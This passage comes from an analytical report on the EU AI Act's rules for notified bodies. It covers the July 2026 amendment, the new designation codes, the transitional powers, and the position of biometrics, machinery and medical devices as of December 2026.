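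A further obstacle is that emotion recognition belongs to the biometrics area of Annex III. If the high-risk rules had applied in January 2026, when there were no standards, a company selling this system would have needed a notified body however well it did in its own assessment. That body would have faced the same questions about thresholds, and the commercial system it assessed would probably have been far larger than this one.

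### Who would have to wait?

For most uses on the Annex III list, such as the hiring tool, a shortage of notified bodies makes no difference. In the Commission's consultations, businesses complained mainly about missing standards and guidance. Among companies developing AI, 62 named these as an obstacle and 52 named uncertainty about which rules applied to them. Respondents also mentioned the capacity of notified bodies, but the staff document does not give the number who did.

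The short-term case for a bottleneck is strongest in biometrics. The number of systems may be small, but even a few applicants can cause a queue if hardly anyone is authorised to assess their systems. Under the original timetable, that queue could have formed in August 2026, before the standards were ready.

AI in medical devices and other regulated products had a year longer, but is likely to produce more work for notified bodies. Medical device bodies do not seem to be short of staff overall. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, an article from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the bodies' staffing fell because they had less work. Certificates under the two medical device regulations rose from 11,292 in 2024 to 16,453 in 2025, after doubling in each of the two previous years.

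That is hard to reconcile with a general shortage of capacity. There may still have been a shortage of AI specialists, since an expert on hip implants can't easily take over the review of a neural network. But some bodies seem to have had room to retrain people, if they knew which standards to train them on.

There is much less evidence for other products, such as radio equipment, machinery and toys. If standards are late, manufacturers of these products could have to turn to notified bodies that have never had to assess AI.

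### The Commission's diagnosis and the countries' replies

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) argued that the Act was more burdensome than expected because of delays in naming authorities and designating conformity assessment bodies, and a lack of standards, guidance and compliance tools.

Its main remedy was to postpone the high-risk rules until the Commission confirmed that standards or other support tools were available, but no later than 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. For notified bodies, it proposed a single application and assessment for companies seeking designation under both the AI Act and a product law, and a set of NANDO codes for types of AI system. Bodies already designated under product laws would have 18 months in which they could apply for designation under the AI Act.

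The evidence supports the diagnosis but only partly supports the remedy. The proposal did not make the start of the rules depend on having enough notified bodies, so the rules could have begun with standards in place but too few assessors. The Commission did no impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that not all stakeholders accepted this reason.

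Consumer groups and other NGOs had argued against slowing down because companies might stop investing in compliance. Certifiers could also have less reason to hire AI specialists if their first customers may be two years away. BSI (2026), a certification company, wanted to ensure that existing notified bodies could not use a single application to bypass the AI Act's own requirements, including the ability to carry out tests themselves. BSI also has a commercial interest in strict entry requirements, which can keep out competitors.

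In February 2026, 21 countries commented on a revised draft, and the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects their comments. Denmark and Ireland preferred fixed dates to a start that depended on a Commission decision. Denmark also wanted guidance on the high-risk requirements at least six months before they applied. Estonia asked the drafters to specify which "implementation challenges" they meant, because the text was hard to follow for anyone who had not worked on the Act.

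Ireland noted that the single application for notified bodies was available only where the product law already provided for such a procedure, which the Radio Equipment Directive does not. Authorities and certifiers for radio equipment would therefore face the same obstacles as before. Ireland also asked for further consideration of Germany's suggestion either to extend the deadline for setting up national authorities, which had passed six months earlier, or to hold off on legal action against countries that had missed it.

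## The July 2026 amendment and the position in December 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for Annex III systems would have begun to apply. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The legislators chose fixed dates, as Denmark and Ireland had asked, instead of the flexible start the Commission had proposed.

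The amendment also makes it easier for some companies to become notified bodies and removes some products from notified bodies' remit. But one change, which the recitals describe as a technical correction, gives them more work.

### One application for two designations

Under the new Article 28(8), a body that seeks designation under both the AI Act and a product law in Section A can submit one application and go through one assessment. A body that already has its product designation can use the same procedure to add an AI designation. The authorities have to cooperate and avoid duplicating work, but they must still check the requirements of both laws. A body with designations under several Section A laws applies for AI designation only once, and that designation covers all of them.

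The procedure is available only if the product law itself provides for it. The final text kept this condition despite Ireland's comment about radio equipment. Recital 17 mentions the two medical device regulations as examples of Section A laws, but the condition applies to them as well. Legislators therefore have to provide for the procedure in each product law as well as in the AI Act.

A company that wants to assess only stand-alone biometric software gains nothing, because it has no product designation to combine with the new one. This is unfortunate because biometric systems will need notified bodies eight months before AI in products does.

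Article 28(9) could help countries that have not named an authority for AI. Where the single application exists, the authority for the product law also handles the AI part, unless the country appoints another.

Germany had already adopted a broader version of this idea. According to the *Notification* page of the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), existing product authorities take on the corresponding AI tasks unless the government or parliament decides otherwise. The agency therefore considered itself responsible for AI in radio equipment before parliament had passed the German bill. Some German certifiers had an authority to approach although Germany had not formally completed its arrangements, but it was unclear whether a biometrics specialist did.

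### The new codes and a sample application

Authorities had lacked a common way to describe which AI systems a body may assess. The new Annex XIV provides one, and authorities must use its codes when they notify a body through NANDO.

| Codes | What they describe |
|---|---|
| AIP 0102 to 0112 | AI covered by each of the product laws in Section A |
| AIB 0201 to 0203 | Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition |
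| AIH 0101 | Symbolic AI, expert systems, search and optimisation |
| AIH 0201 to 0205 | Machine learning, divided into structured data, signals and audio, text, images and video, and systems that learn from their environment |
| AIH 0301 | Generative AI and systems based on general-purpose models |
| AIH 0401 | Other emerging technologies, including agentic AI |

The AIP and AIB codes describe where the system is used, and the AIH codes describe the technology. A company that wants to certify the face identification system for stadiums would apply for AIB 0201 together with AIH 0204, the code for machine learning on images and video. For AI in radio equipment, it would replace AIB 0201 with AIP 0106.

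After the usual assessment and objection period, the company could assess the stadium system, but it would also need AIB 0203 to assess a camera that recognises emotions.

The technology codes could cause more trouble. If the stadium's supplier rebuilt its system on a general-purpose model, the image code would no longer cover it, because the machine learning codes exclude such systems. The notified body would need AIH 0301 before it could assess the new version. The annex also does not specify how an authority should treat a system that combines several technologies.

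Older kinds of machine learning get five codes, while a single code, AIH 0301, covers all generative AI. Readers can therefore tell little from an AIH 0301 entry about whether the body has experience with text, images or speech. AIH 0401 is even vaguer because it covers technologies that the annex does not name, and it is hard to see how a company could prove its competence in them. The Commission can add, remove or move codes by delegated act, unless Parliament or the Council objects.

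The codes are also a poor fit for the rule that one AI designation covers all the product laws a body certifies under. A body that certifies both lifts and toys may understand the AI in only one of them. The technology codes would limit what it could assess, but they don't distinguish between a camera in a lift and one in a doll.

### When does the temporary power end?

A body designated under a Section A law may assess AI in the products that law covers without first obtaining an AI designation. The 2024 Act already allowed this if the product authority had checked the body against four of the AI Act's requirements. Under the amended Article 43(3), the evidence of that check must come from the assessment behind the body's existing notification. A body last assessed before the AI Act existed may therefore struggle to show that anyone checked its knowledge of AI.

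The amendment also introduces a time limit, but recital 18 and Article 43(3) describe it differently. Under the recital, the bodies have the power for 18 months from 27 July 2026. The article requires them to apply for an AI designation by 28 January 2028 but sets no end date for the power.

If the recital is right, the power is almost no use, because it would expire about six months before 2 August 2028, when manufacturers first have to meet the AI requirements. Before then, notified bodies could use it only for manufacturers who wanted an early assessment. From August 2028 every notified body would need a full AI designation, and products could be held up if the authorities had not finished processing the designations.

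If only the application is due by January 2028, a body that applies in time can presumably keep assessing AI while its authority considers the application, which makes the power useful when the duties start. But the article doesn't specify what happens if the authority takes years, or whether a body that misses the deadline loses the power at once.

The second reading is better. In EU law a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it, and a transitional power that expires before anyone needs it makes little sense. The mismatch may be left over from the Commission's proposal, which would have allowed the product rules to start before August 2028. Once the legislators fixed that date, the 18 months could no longer overlap with the new duties.

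The recital still creates a risk for notified bodies and their clients, because a competitor or an authority could use it to challenge a certificate. The safest course is to obtain the designation before August 2028. A body that applies on the last day leaves its authority 187 days to complete the designation. The most recent successful applicants under the medical device rules needed about two years, though that procedure is heavier.

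### Which products still need a notified body?

AI in a regulated product can be high-risk if it is a safety component. Under the new definition, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The provider determines that purpose. AI that serves only convenience, performance, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety doesn't qualify.

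The exclusion does not cover AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, which always counts as a safety component under Article 6(1b). For example, software that sends lift cars to the busiest floors is a safety component if a malfunction could make a car move with its doors open, even though its purpose seems to be efficiency. The change should therefore settle some easy cases, but providers and authorities can still disagree about what might happen when a system fails.

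The reduction is clearer for products that need outside assessment only because of other risks, such as interference with radio signals. Under Article 6(1c), that assessment no longer makes their AI high-risk. Some makers of connected devices will therefore not have to meet the AI requirements at all.

The European Union also moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to AI in machines. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act. The codes for product laws start at 0102 because machinery was first on the list.

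Some machinery still needs a notified body, because the Machinery Regulation already requires outside assessment for certain safety components that use machine learning. But the bodies no longer need an AI Act designation for this work. The Commission must carry over the AI Act's requirements for the AI itself, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The amendment does not require it to carry over the Act's requirements for notified bodies. Unless the machinery authorities themselves require AI expertise, a machinery body may have to meet a lower standard for designation than a body for toys.

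Manufacturers also keep their choice of assessment procedure where a product law offers one. Under the amended Article 43(3), a product does not need a notified body merely because it contains high-risk AI. This supports the view of Jacobs and colleagues that such products can be high-risk even though their makers may avoid outside assessment.

However, the article still lets a manufacturer avoid a notified body only if it applies standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. If none exist, the manufacturer must use a notified body under one sentence, while under another, AI alone cannot force it to do so. Recital 20 describes manufacturers as relying on standards for both the product law and the AI Act, which suggests that the condition still holds. If it does, toy makers could still have to use notified bodies in August 2028 because the standards are late.

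### More audits and a way to delay them

The new Article 43(3) also requires an assessment of the provider's quality management system for AI in Section A products, and applies Annex VII's rules on periodic audits. Jacobs and colleagues had criticised product laws under which nobody audits the company, and the new requirements close that gap.

This change gives notified bodies additional work over the whole life of a certificate, although Recital 18 calls it a "technical correction". The change should be modest for medical devices, where manufacturers can include the AI procedures in their existing quality management system. It will be larger in sectors where the assessment has covered only the product. This is probably the most useful part of the amendment for people worried about AI systems that change after sale.

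Other provisions may reduce the work further. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where a product law already gives equal or better protection, so that particular AI requirements can be limited. If the Commission takes until then, notified bodies will learn the result only a year before the product rules start, which is late for deciding whom to hire and train. Notified bodies will also have to accept a simplified form of technical documentation from smaller companies.

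The transitional rule could affect early demand more. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start, recital 39 allows it to keep selling the same type and model without certification, as long as the design stays unchanged. The stadium's supplier could therefore avoid the notified body by making its first sale in November 2027. A significant design change would end the exemption, and software suppliers usually change their designs often. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

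This should spread out the first wave of applications. It also gives companies a reason to rush systems onto the market just before the deadline, and those systems may stay in use for years without an outside assessment.

### Assessments on behalf of the AI Office

The amendment gives the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising the providers of two categories of AI systems. The first covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group. This category excludes AI in Annex I products and in several sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. The second covers systems that are, or are part of, very large online platforms or search engines.

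If one of these systems is high-risk and needs outside assessment, Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for that assessment. The provider applies to the Commission, which must give the assessment to a notified body designated under the AI Act. The body acts on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the body performs it badly. The provider pays the body directly.

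In practice the rule mainly concerns biometrics, the only part of Annex III where notified bodies have a role. It would apply, for example, to an AI company that sells emotion recognition software based on its own model. The Commission appears to choose the notified body in these cases, whereas providers otherwise choose their own. That should make it harder for providers to shop around for a lenient assessor, and it partly answers the objection that private bodies depend on the companies they assess.

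The amendment does not create any new assessors. Because the Commission has to use notified bodies, AI Office staff can't do the assessments themselves if none is available. For the emotion recognition software, the Commission would need a body with both AIB 0203 and AIH 0301.

### What was ready by December 2026?

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a note updated in October 2026, reports that one harmonised standard on quality management systems for AI providers appeared that month and that the others were still in development. That one standard won't be enough to let biometric providers choose internal control, because the law also covers matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight.

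At the last broad count, in mid-June, 18 of the 27 countries had no notifying authority. The number may well have fallen since, but an authority named in the autumn of 2026 has little time, because biometric certifiers have to apply, pass their assessment and then examine their first clients' systems by 2 December 2027.

It is harder to establish how many bodies had an AI designation by early December. NANDO is the authoritative list, and only an entry under the AI Act counts. A body listed under the medical devices regulation may have the temporary power to assess AI, but that listing alone does not prove that the authority checked the body's expertise in AI.

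Applicants also need to know what the authorities will expect of them. The Commission planned guidelines on the competences and designation of conformity assessment bodies, according to a document on IPEX, a website where the EU's parliaments exchange information. It is not clear that the Commission has published them. The amendment sets deadlines for other guidance, including 1 August 2027 for guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws, but none for guidance on designation.

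Critics who wanted a lighter law were disappointed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU had mostly gained time. This is largely fair for biometric systems, where the date has moved but the assessment procedure is the same, but less so for machinery and some radio equipment, where the law has changed. Consumer groups had opposed any delay, though they at least got a fixed date, which gives companies and certifiers less excuse to wait.

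The planned European Product Act, which is meant to revise the 2008 framework, could bring further changes, perhaps on outsourcing. But new general rules for notified bodies would not automatically apply to those for AI, because the AI Act has its own articles on notified bodies, which legislators would also have to amend.

### Will medical devices leave the system?

On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's public health committee voted on a revision of the two medical device regulations. The Commission had proposed the revision a year earlier. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the proposal but added some changes. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text before the law can change.

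The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned on the day of the vote that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, though that doesn't make the warning wrong. Pharma Deutschland, an industry association, had welcomed many improvements in the committee's draft in July (*Medizinprodukte-Verordnung*, 2026). According to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*, specialists at a conference in Barcelona called for a more streamlined framework for AI in healthcare products.

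The exceptions that worry the TÜV-Verband could move medical devices into Section B, as happened with machinery, but they could also be narrower. There is no final text yet, so the move is not settled.

A move would considerably change the market for AI assessment. Software that looks for tumours in scans would still need a notified body under medical device law, but that body would no longer need an AI Act designation. The AI requirements would apply to the software through the medical device rules, and their strictness would depend on what the legislators or the Commission wrote there. The AI Act would also lose the 51 medical device bodies that NANDO listed in October 2025, which are probably its best source of experienced applicants for designation.

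For now these bodies have to prepare for both outcomes. Their deadline to apply for an AI designation is 28 January 2028, and they may have to start hiring specialists and collecting evidence before they know whether they will need the designation.
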